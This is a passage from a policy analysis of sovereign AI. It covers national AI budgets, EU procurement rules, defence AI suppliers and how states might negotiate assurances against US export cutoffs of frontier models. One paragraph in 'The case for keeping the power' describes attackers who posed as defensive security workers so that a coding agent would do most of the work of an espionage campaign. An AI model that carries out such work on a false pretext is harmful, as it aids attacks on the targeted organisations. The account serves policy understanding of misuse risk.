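The Accord can still be useful to a buyer that asks for the full report instead of a certificate and has the auditor answer a few written questions about the version it buys, such as whether that version has the same classifiers as the one the auditor examined. A group of allied governments would have a better chance of getting answers than one ministry. The audit would then be decent evidence of how carefully the developer works. The buyer would still have to rely on its own repeat tests for evidence that a foreign government has changed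 the model.

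## Industrial policy: what to build, share or keep buying

Repeat tests, fallback machines and trained reviewers all cost money that ministers may prefer to spend on a national AI model, which makes a better announcement and seems to solve the whole problem at once. Governments call all of these "sovereign AI", although they differ greatly in price and in what they protect.

### Four aims and their prices

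Most sovereign AI programmes pursue at least one of four aims: training leading models, running models domestically, adapting open-weight models, and retaining people who can evaluate models.

| Aim | Rough cost | Compulsion it guards against | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leading models | Billions of dollars, repeated with each generation | A foreign order to withdraw, loosen or tighten the model | Imported chips; orders from the country's own government |
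| Running models at home | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden withdrawal; changes the buyer hasn't accepted | New versions; more chips |
| Adapting open-weight models | Under $10 million per model, about once a year | Refusals or political content that another state required | The next base model |
| Keeping evaluators | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Secret changes, which evaluators may detect but can't prevent | Continuity of service |

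The last three cost ranges come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who offer them only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They fit real cases fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluation teams in any government, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips and costs about €500 million to build and run for six years. A government needs far fewer chips to keep essential services going, so the range for running models domestically looks reasonable.

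Headline budgets are a poor guide to these costs. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national programmes by the Center for a New American Security, lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and just over 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is more than $800,000 per chip, many times the price of the hardware, so most of the money must be for other things.

### What a leading model costs to train

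Woodward and Rogoyski cite the research group Epoch AI, which found that the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They also give a figure of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, which deserves less weight because it rests partly on a consultancy's web article.

Anthropic has since given governments a reason to doubt the trend. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that outside estimates of the company's training computation had usually been too high.

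A rough calculation shows what this means in money. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which would cost about $170 million. Many governments could afford that.

They would find it harder to buy the knowledge that makes such a run worthwhile. The final run follows many smaller experiments, some of which fail. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A new national laboratory that spent the same $170 million would very probably get a worse model, and would need to spend again the next year. The statement is therefore good evidence that the final run costs less than people thought, but weak evidence that a newcomer could catch up.

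A country can train a respectable model that isn't a leading one for much less. In South Korea, a consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch and published its weights in a government-backed programme. CNAS records that the model has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion at a time, and that it learned from about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The usual approximation multiplies six by the active parameters and the tokens:

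6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a fiftieth of 10²⁶. The consortium used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, or at most 2.7 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would have cost less than $7 million, though staff, data and earlier experiments would add a good deal.

The cost of matching older models also falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A government can therefore afford to train a model that matches last year's best, but by then a company has often published the weights of a similar model for free. Training from scratch makes most sense as a precaution in case companies stop publishing weights. China's proposed export licences make this risk more serious than it looked a year ago.

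### What national programmes have achieved

The CNAS index lists 184 government-backed projects, excluding those of the United States and China. About 59% of them build computing capacity, 32% develop models and 9% collect data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one project, and 40% of those countries have only one.

The money is much more concentrated, with ten countries accounting for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money governments have already spent, so they reflect plans at least as much as actual spending.

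Most projects still depend on foreign companies. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski give slightly higher figures because they used the April edition of the index. Between April and August, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, and the share of infrastructure projects supplied by Nvidia fell from 52% to 45%. Both changes may be real, but some new projects may not have named a chip supplier yet.

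CNAS found 21 projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of these models are far behind the leaders, but some are useful. Switzerland trained Apertus, which the canton of Ticino adapted to translate confidential documents. It did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. That is a modest achievement because Llama Scout was not a leading model, but a canton that can't send its documents to a foreign server only needs a translator that is good enough.

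*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, compares India and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. They first tried to work with both American and Chinese companies, but moved closer to Washington after the United States restricted exports to them in 2023 because of their Chinese ties. In Joshi's account, the spending has bought good access to American technology and some bargaining power, but not independence.

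India has concentrated on models for its own languages. Sarvam, a government-supported company, covers 22 of them, and rural patients can use its technology to book appointments and consult doctors over WhatsApp. All 38,000 chips in India's national computing programme came from American firms. India is therefore better protected against a foreign developer's neglect than against a US export order. Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds strength in a few areas and spreads its remaining dependence among several partners. Two very unusual countries are not enough evidence that this works everywhere, but the CNAS figures also support it.

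The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against full self-sufficiency, arguing that it is too expensive and slow, and that a country which can't use the best systems will become weaker and more dependent. It recommends that governments get access to leading models, combine their demand, and keep enough domestic computing for critical services. It describes Japan and France as investing in this fallback capacity while staying inside allied supply chains.

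The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. Its argument is still a good one. But it published the report in January 2026, five months before the United States showed how suddenly it could withdraw a leading model. The June order strengthens the case for the report's advice on fallback capacity, but it also makes access look less secure than the report suggested.

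None of these three studies measures whether a national programme kept public services running during the June withdrawal, which would have been the best test. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise, which is a reason to expect mixed results.

### Paying for results, machines, research or shares

With an **advance purchase commitment**, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. Five governments and the Gates Foundation used one in 2009 to get cheaper pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. In November 2025 Britain promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI chips from British companies. The taxpayer pays little or nothing if the product fails, which is a big advantage over a grant.

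The standard is hard to write for AI because a model that meets a fixed score set in 2026 may be obsolete when it arrives in 2028. A better contract would require the model to score close to the best open-weight model available on the delivery date, on the government's own secret tests, and require the developer to hand over the weights. Small companies may still need a loan or a first payment, because they have to pay staff before the government pays them for the model.

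Public computing capacity is useful to a government whichever AI model succeeds. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI action plan divides computing power into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but located in the United Kingdom, and international through foreign partners. This is a sensible way to match machines to risk. But most public supercomputers serve researchers, who can wait in a queue, while a benefits office can't. If a government wants a research machine to double as an emergency fallback, it needs a written right to interrupt other users.

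Grants suit work that no customer would pay for yet. Japan's GENIAC programme pays part of the computing costs of domestic developers. South Korea started its national model programme with five teams and planned to drop some at each review. In January 2026 it dropped two. Naver's team was one of them, partly because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule was strict, but it stopped the state from funding a model built on foreign weights as if it were domestic. Regular reviews of several teams also make it easier to stop funding a weak one than if the state had backed a single national champion.

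Canada took a less strict approach. In December 2024 it promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer, to buy computing capacity in Canada. The American company CoreWeave was to run the data centre, so the machines are in Canada but still exposed to US law.

An **equity stake** gives the state a share of any profit and perhaps a vote on selling the company, but much less control over how the company trains a model. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns part of Mistral, whose other shareholders include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, American investment funds and Nvidia. A state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may also find it hard to admit that another company has a better product.

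A government that mainly fears a foreign takeover can often prevent one without buying shares. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that the Netherlands blocked an American acquisition of Solvinity, the company that operates the country's digital identity system. To do this, the Dutch government needed a legal power and the will to use it, but no investment budget.

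### Preference rules and joint purchasing in the EU

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is the most ambitious current attempt to change the market through purchasing. The Commission proposed it on 3 June, nine days before the US export order. It was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the end of 2027 as the target for adoption.

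The Act would set four levels for cloud services, different from those in the Commission's earlier framework. ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* summarises them. Level 1 requires data to stay in the EU. Level 2 requires providers to show independence from non-EU countries. Level 3 requires them to be under EU ownership and control, though the Commission can recognise some outsiders. Level 4 requires full control of the software supply chain, with no interference from another state.

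All public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Governments would assess which activities matter for public order, including defence and policing, and those activities would need level 2 or higher. A body could depart from the rule if no recognised service met its need, if a recent tender had failed, or if the cost would be disproportionate. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, notes that the proposal does not define "disproportionate". Under another EU proposal, a price difference above 25% is presumed disproportionate.

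The levels are written for cloud services. For AI systems, the purchasing articles rely mainly on award criteria that favour bidders who use European technology. Under the Act, these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive", and its introductory text suggests giving them up to 15 of 120 points. Eubelius doubts that anyone can guarantee a criterion will not decide a close contest.

The 15 points for European added value can decide who wins a contract. Suppose price is worth 50 points and other quality 55. An American company makes the cheapest bid and gets all 50 points for price. A European company asks 30% more, so it gets 50 ÷ 1.3, or about 38.5. If the two score equally on other quality, but the European company gets 12 points for added value and the American company none, the European company wins by about half a point.

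Paying 30% more may be worthwhile if the buyer gets a service that a foreign state can't switch off. But the criteria reward European origin, which doesn't guarantee this. A Dutch company using American chips and an American model might earn points for its own software and could still lose the model after one order from Washington. A better criterion would be how long the service would continue if a foreign state ordered every company under its law to stop helping. An American developer that delivered its weights to the buyer might then score higher than a European reseller.

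The Act also sets an aim of awarding at least 25% of cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized firms. This should help newcomers compete with the big European incumbents that preference rules tend to protect. The article doesn't restrict whose model the small firm uses, so a reseller of Claude could count towards the target.

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso criticise the Act for doing too little. They argue that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign" clouds involving the large American providers, that about 70% of public activities would need only level 1, and that the assessment ignores hardware. On this view, the Act would mostly preserve the present market. Both criticisms can be right, because a rule may raise prices for some buyers and still leave most of the dependence in place.

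The Act would allow **joint purchasing** by letting the Commission buy cloud and AI services for national authorities once at least two member states agree. Public bodies could also share spare computing capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation", charging each other no more than cost. European governments have a clear reason to combine their demand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Britain's public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 at $1.6 billion, Germany's at $505 million and France's at $320 million. France's twelve-year total would pay for fewer than two training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

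A joint buyer can demand contract terms that a developer would refuse a single ministry. But if all its members depend on one supplier, a single order from a foreign state could affect them all, so it should choose at least two suppliers under different states' laws. Joint purchasing will also be slow, and an army with an urgent need shouldn't have to wait for it.

The Act would cost the EU budget only about €35 million from 2028 to 2034, with about €54 million more coming from fees. Most of the cost would fall on the public bodies that have to change suppliers or pay more.

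### Mistral, Helsing and the domestic champion

Mistral is the clearest European example of a dual-use developer. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company (Helsing, 2025). Ukraine has used Helsing's strike drones, and the company also works on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet. The partners are developing vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions for a machine to carry out. According to Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), these models should help defence platforms interpret their surroundings, communicate with operators and make quick decisions.

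Other customers followed. *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) reports that the French armed forces and the ministry's agencies got access to Mistral's models, products and scientists in January 2026. In May, Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral covering commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space (Airbus, 2026). Singapore's defence technology agency is working with Mistral on AI agents and drone navigation, according to FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce there. These are mostly the companies' own announcements and give no test results, so they are better evidence of demand for a supplier outside the United States and China than of how well its products work.

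Buying from Mistral lets France avoid one important risk, because the US government can't order a French company to retrain its model in the way it might order Anthropic. The US could still restrict Mistral's access to Nvidia chips or put pressure on its American investors.

The German and Singaporean armed forces reduce their exposure to the US government but take on exposure to the French government. French law lets the government make companies put defence orders first, and a 2023 law widened its power to requisition people, goods and services for national security. France could also ask Mistral to loosen refusals for French forces without telling foreign customers, as the Pentagon asked American developers to do. There is no public sign that it has.

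European allies have blocked each other's arms exports before. Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018 after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Its reason was defensible, but the ban also kept British companies from delivering exports with German parts, and Britain complained. A drone that combines German software with a French AI model could get caught in a similar dispute.

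The EU is seeking powers of its own. Jahangir reports that the bloc's new chip proposals would let the Commission prioritise production in a supply crisis and override existing commercial contracts. That would help a European hospital short of chips, but a buyer in Brazil or Canada should add the EU to its exposure register because its own orders could be displaced.

A government can also compel a domestic champion to change its safety features. If it can order the company to remove limits on surveillance, its own citizens have less protection than they would from a foreign developer that could refuse. This is a serious argument against simply replacing Anthropic with a national firm. A government that funds a developer should therefore set out in statute its own power to change safety features, and require a judge's approval and notice to a parliamentary committee when it uses that power.

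Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics told Brussels Signal that the EU's plan would let governments choose domestic firms even when a foreign competitor is cheaper or more capable (*Protectionist EU cloud rules will curb US big tech firms' access*, 2026). An office that has to use a weaker model may make more mistakes, and an army may lose to an enemy with better tools. A protected company also has less reason to improve. These drawbacks are easier to justify for work that has to continue after a foreign order than for ordinary office tasks, where a short interruption does little harm.

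### Dividing 500 million euros

Suppose a mid-sized European country with no leading AI developer has €500 million to spend over five years, on top of its ordinary budget for buying AI. The ordinary budget is kept separate because most offices should keep using the best foreign models they can get. The country could divide the €500 million as follows.

| Aim | Five-year budget | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
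| Running models at home | €260 million | About 2,000 accelerators at two sites, with staff, power and replacements |
| Keeping evaluators | €120 million | A team of about 120 with its own test machines |
| Adapting open-weight models | €70 million | Four specialised models, renewed every year |
| Training leading models | €50 million | A share in a joint purchase commitment, payable on delivery |

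**Running models at home** gets the most money because hardware is expensive and because it is the only one of the four options that can keep services running immediately after an order. The accelerators cost €100 million, at an assumed €50,000 each including servers and networking. Buildings and security cost another €40 million, five years of electricity about €20 million, and 60 operators €36 million. Replacing half the accelerators in the fourth year costs €50 million, which leaves €14 million in reserve.

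At 64 accelerators per copy, the two sites could run about 31 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. That should cover the most urgent services but not the whole civil service. The facility costs €52 million a year, nearly 20 times the standby budget of the benefits agency in the earlier example. If only five agencies would use it, the government should build a much smaller one or share one with a neighbouring country. It should buy most of the chips early, even though later ones will be better, in case a new export rule stops deliveries.

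**The evaluators** get €24 million a year. About €15.6 million pays for 120 people at an average cost of €130,000, and the rest pays for test machines, secure rooms and training. Although evaluators can't keep a service running, the government needs them to accept a model, prove a breach of contract, approve a fallback and decide whether the joint purchase has met its standard. Hiring will be the hard part. A government could start with 40 good evaluators, who would be more useful than 120 mediocre ones, and spend the rest of the money on fellowships until it finds more.

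Adapting models costs €14 million a year, with about €3 million for each of four models and €2 million for shared data. One model might cover the national language and law, and the other three tax, health and defence. If an ordinary model with good instructions does as well as the adapted one, the country should drop the project.

The remaining €50 million for training is deliberately small because spending the whole €500 million on training would pay for only about three runs of 10²⁶ operations and leave nothing for researchers, experiments or machines to serve the model. A joint commitment works better, since five countries offering €50 million each could promise €250 million to any developer that delivers a strong model's weights under agreed terms. If no developer has met the standard by the end of the third year, each country can move its share to computing capacity.

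This split would be wrong for some countries. France and South Korea already have developers worth supporting, so they could reasonably put more into training. If China's licences and new American restrictions ended the supply of good open-weight models, every country would have a stronger reason to put more into training, and the money for adapting models could go to a joint training project instead. A country with only €50 million should hire evaluators first, store the weights of several open models, and pay a neighbour for guaranteed time on its computers.

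## Negotiating assurances from allied governments

However a country divides its budget, most of its offices will keep using the newest American models, and nothing it builds at home can stop the US government from withdrawing them. Woodward and Rogoyski think this applies even to Britain, despite its strong testing institute and growing public computing capacity, and describe its remaining exposure as mainly diplomatic. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a company's promises have to give way to a government order, so only the US government can offer an assurance against its own powers.

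### Five requests

A state that depends on an ally's AI could ask that ally for advance notice of any order, an exemption for its own government, a wind-down period, consultation on changes to safety features, and a promise not to demand hidden changes.

Allied governments had no warning in June 2026. US rules already let officials revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". An ally could ask for ten working days' notice and a chance to fix the problem first in ordinary cases, and for a call to a named duty officer in an emergency. Chavez would also require the United States to state which legal power it is using, so that a government cutoff can't be presented as the company's own decision.

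An exemption would let named agencies keep using a model when other foreign users lose access. It would have to be in place before the cutoff, since the developer needs to know which accounts to keep open. The ally should register its accounts with the developer by then, and make sure the exemption covers its contractors, its staff of other nationalities and the developer's foreign engineers.

The United States has allowed wind-down periods even for companies it distrusts. After banning the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, it let American users receive updates for a time, and it licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running. No rule required officials to do this in either case. A 30-day wind-down for an AI model need not leave a dangerous function available, because the Commerce Department could block cyber work at once and still let a welfare office finish its letters.

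Consultation would let allied cyber agencies try a new classifier on their own work before it became compulsory, though they wouldn't have a veto. The British and American testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together, so a channel for consultation already exists. The United States would have to share some details of the weakness it wanted to fix, but could reasonably share them with only a few people who have security clearance.

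An allied government probably won't promise never to demand hidden changes, because intelligence services seldom rule out a method. It could more honestly promise to tell one cleared official in the purchasing government, within 30 days, about any change it has required to a model that the purchasing government uses.

| Assurance | Quickest way to grant it | More durable form | How the US could withdraw it |
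|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an order | Commerce Department policy | Amendment to export control law | Declare an emergency or change the policy |
| Exemption for allied governments | Commerce Department rule or list | Statute or treaty | Remove a name from the list |
| Wind-down period | Temporary licence issued with each order | Statute that requires one | Leave it out of the next order |
| Consultation on safety features | Agreement between testing institutes | Statute that gives the US institute this duty | Stop inviting the ally |
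| No hidden changes | Presidential directive | Statute that requires a judge's approval | Issue a secret order that contradicts it |

A president can grant most of these assurances quickly, and a successor can cancel them as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Chavez points out that the powers to cut off an ally are in permanent laws, while any restraint on those powers is usually in an order or a programme.

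A statute is harder to undo, though Congress often lets the president waive such limits for national security. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on remote use of controlled technology, would be a natural place for an exemption for allies. If the bill lapses in January and its sponsors reintroduce it, allied embassies will have another chance to ask for that exemption.

Treaties can go further. The UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2014) describes a treaty that lets approved British and American government bodies and companies exchange certain defence equipment and information without a US arms export licence. Its obligations are legally binding, but the two governments signed it in 2007 and it took effect only in 2012. It also excludes a list of American items, according to the UK government's 2020 guidance. The British defence ministry couldn't have relied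 on the treaty in June, because it covers the arms export rules and the order on Fable 5 came under the Commerce Department's separate rules for dual-use technology. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

A state that relies on Chinese models could ask China for similar assurances, such as automatic approval under its draft licensing rule, but it could hardly enforce them in a Chinese court.

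### Allied reactions at the G7 and NATO

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the June order. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Western allies as unsettled by it. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Politicians who rarely agree drew the same conclusion. In Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, complained of an American "nobody but us" mentality and called for European models. A prominent French far-right leader, quoted by Semafor, said that countries without their own frontier models would always depend on other powers' choices.

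In private, the leaders seem to have been more interested in regaining access to the models. They reportedly discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for vetted allies and companies. But the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access about three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

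NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Commerce lifted the controls. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), written just before the meeting, reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. European allies were frustrated that the United States kept switching between restricting and widening access, but Stanciuc expected the subject to barely feature on the official agenda. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) notes that, as the summit opened, the European Commission acknowledged in a new cybersecurity plan that the availability of frontier AI often depends on opaque decisions made outside the EU.

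### Pax Silica and other American offers

The declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a general American promise of access. Seven countries signed it in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. In the text printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology and name frontier models as one area for cooperation. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or provide any remedy for one that loses access.

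The Pax Silica declaration is also "not legally binding", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. When India joined in February, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, rejected "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Commerce issued its order on Fable 5 four months later.

The EU joined Pax Silica while that order was still in force. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that France had held up the decision in March, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June. The Commission joined on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask the United States to confirm this.

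In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) writes that guaranteed access to chips and models was the main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, when he went to Washington to sign. He returned without even an informal guarantee of either. France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy American chip export controls, but the EU got no protection from American export rules.

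Pax Silica could still be a useful forum for allies to seek assurances together. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges complaints that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada, but thinks it is better placed than similar groups.

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated a better assurance than the EU has. The United States promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they meet agreed security terms, and officials called that promise "ironclad" this spring. The Emirates had accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. The promise isn't law and doesn't cover models, but it shows that the United States will give an assurance when it gets enough in return.

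Another possible route is the American AI Exports Program, which backs groups of US companies that sell AI abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that these groups can get financing and preferential export licensing, though the programme's final shape was still unclear in August. Chavez proposes testing limits on cutoffs in the programme's contracts and later putting them into law. A buyer would get firmer terms, but buying chips, cloud service and models as one American package might make it more dependent.

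Reiners, writing for the think tank CEPA in October, makes the simpler proposal that the United States guarantee European access to its AI technology. That would suit Europe well, but a blanket guarantee is hard to believe, since no president would promise to leave a dangerous model running. Chavez's narrower version is more credible. It would let the United States cut off an ally only on listed grounds, such as sanctions evasion, stolen weights or a serious security breach, and would require the narrowest restriction that solves the problem.

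### Defence supply arrangements

Defence ministries already have a kind of supply promise, the security-of-supply arrangement, which lets the Pentagon and an allied ministry each ask for priority on orders from the other country's companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) listed eight partners, plus a similar memorandum with Canada. The Pentagon's current list has 18 partners, plus Canada.

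These arrangements cover defence "goods and services", and neither description mentions software or AI models. A hosted model is arguably a service, and US agencies already use the priorities power behind the arrangements for software. The wording may differ between countries, so officials should check whether their own arrangement mentions software and ask the Pentagon to confirm in writing that it covers hosted models and updates. A welfare ministry probably can't use such an arrangement.

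Even if the arrangements had clearly referred to AI, they wouldn't have helped in June. They are non-binding, and the Congressional Research Service warns that partners may be more likely to break them in an emergency. They can also move a buyer's order ahead of others, but they don't grant an export licence. According to the Pentagon's announcement of its arrangement with Estonia, the Pentagon decides whether a programme qualifies and the Commerce Department authorises the priority rating. An allied army asking for priority on Fable 5 would therefore have needed approval from the Commerce Department, which had just restricted it.

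Allies could try to add AI terms when they next revise these texts. The UK government's *DSPCR chapter 13 security of supply* is a good starting point because it defines security of supply to include using goods and services "under appropriate United Kingdom (UK) control". That wording could cover changes to a safety feature as well as late deliveries.

### Why such promises are hard to believe

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the underlying problem in 2019 and called it weaponised interdependence. International networks often depend on a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, where the hubs are a handful of companies and the cloud services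 that deliver their models.

A state that controls a system others depend on may not have to use that power to get its way. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The bank, which was already appealing a Swiss decision to revoke its licence, dropped the appeal the next day and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. Similarly, a ministry that fears losing its AI model might give way in an unrelated dispute before anyone issues an order.

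CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* suggests that the United States could ask cloud companies to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland. This is only a scenario, but it shows the weakness of any promise between allies. Denmark would need such a promise most during a serious quarrel with the United States, when an American president would also have the most reason to break it.

Which governments count as allies can also change. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. According to the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Poland and the three Baltic states faced stricter licensing than other EU members, although they strongly supported many American security policies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before its main obligations took effect.

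Satellite navigation is the closest historical comparison. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. But it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe went on to build its own system, Galileo, which began initial services in 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. The three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

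Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances about a vital technology are never fully credible, even between allies. They think assurances about AI are still less credible, because the models belong to private companies that have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

The 2007 commitment is also more hopeful, because the United States made its promise more believable by giving up the equipment it would need to break it. The nearest equivalent in AI is to let an ally hold a copy of the weights. But a Galileo-style alternative would be much harder in AI, since a satellite can stay useful for a decade or more and a leading model may be outdated within a year.

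### What restrains a producer state

Reiners thinks Europeans have exaggerated the danger. On this view, the June order was a hasty response to a reported security flaw, using the only tool available, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by making its most profitable companies stop selling. The administration understands the commercial risk. In 2025 it relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that tight restrictions would hand the market to Huawei. The same reasoning applies to European buyers, who can download Chinese open-weight models.

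This is a good argument against deliberate, repeated cutoffs. It is less reassuring about the risk of another hasty one, since American companies stood to lose foreign revenue in June and the order still went ahead.

Allies also control things that the United States needs. *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, by Dada, lists the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese manufacturing equipment, and proposes that these countries form a coalition to bargain for access to models. Dada also suggests inviting American companies to build data centres in Europe in return for access agreements. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with more than 75% in the United States. The new data centres would still be exposed to US law, but their owners would have money at stake in Europe and a reason to lobby in Washington.

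The Netherlands has real leverage because it could stop exporting ASML's chipmaking machines, but the effect would be slow. A US order can stop a model in one evening, while existing chip factories would keep running for some time without new machines. The first companies to suffer would probably include chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments the Dutch would want on their side. Threatening to stop exports may deter a long campaign of pressure, but it wouldn't restore a benefits service within days. A country with no important place in the supply chain has even less leverage and would need others to bargain for it.

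### The case for keeping the power

American officials have serious reasons to refuse an unconditional promise. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The group told the model it was doing defensive security work, and the model carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. These figures come from Anthropic alone, but the incident illustrates how someone could misuse a closed American model through ordinary commercial accounts. Mythos, a more capable model, found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, according to Stanciuc.

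Each exemption also creates more accounts for an attacker to steal. If spies had taken over an allied ministry's account, ten days' notice would give them ten more days of access. The Biden administration's tiers supposedly reflected how well each country could stop chips from being smuggled to places like China and Russia, and an American official could fairly ask whether a ministry's password security and contractors would similarly prevent leaks to rivals.

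Allied defenders need the same abilities that make a model dangerous, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers build ways to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when general access stops.

An ally could make this easier by offering in return to verify every user, keep logs, report misuse within a day and let the United States suspend a single compromised account at once. An American official could then deal with a stolen password without cutting off the ally's whole government. The logs might show the United States how the ally's intelligence service works, so the ally should keep them on its own machines and share only the records of a specific incident.

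### Ranking the assurances

The ranking below is for a government that has a tested fallback model and wants protection for both civilian and military users.

| Assurance | Value to the buyer | Likelihood of being kept | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for allied governments | 1st | 3rd | It keeps the newest model running, but a political quarrel could end it |
| Wind-down period | 2nd | 2nd | It gives time for an orderly switch, and the US can still block the dangerous functions at once |
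| No hidden changes | 3rd | 5th | It protects against the change that is hardest to detect, but a breach might never come to light |
| Notice before an order | 4th | 4th | Even two days would help, but officials would probably skip it in an emergency |
| Consultation on safety features | 5th | 1st | It is cheap and useful to both sides, but gives the ally no veto |

Some buyers would rank these assurances differently. An army that uses AI to analyse intelligence might value protection from hidden changes most, and a government with no fallback would put the wind-down period first.

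For most dependent states, the wind-down period is the best first request. The United States can grant it without declaring any country permanently trustworthy, and everyone can see whether the next order includes it. An exemption is more valuable but will be harder to negotiate, so smaller countries should probably seek one as a group. Dependent states should accept consultation whenever the United States offers it, but shouldn't give up much in return.
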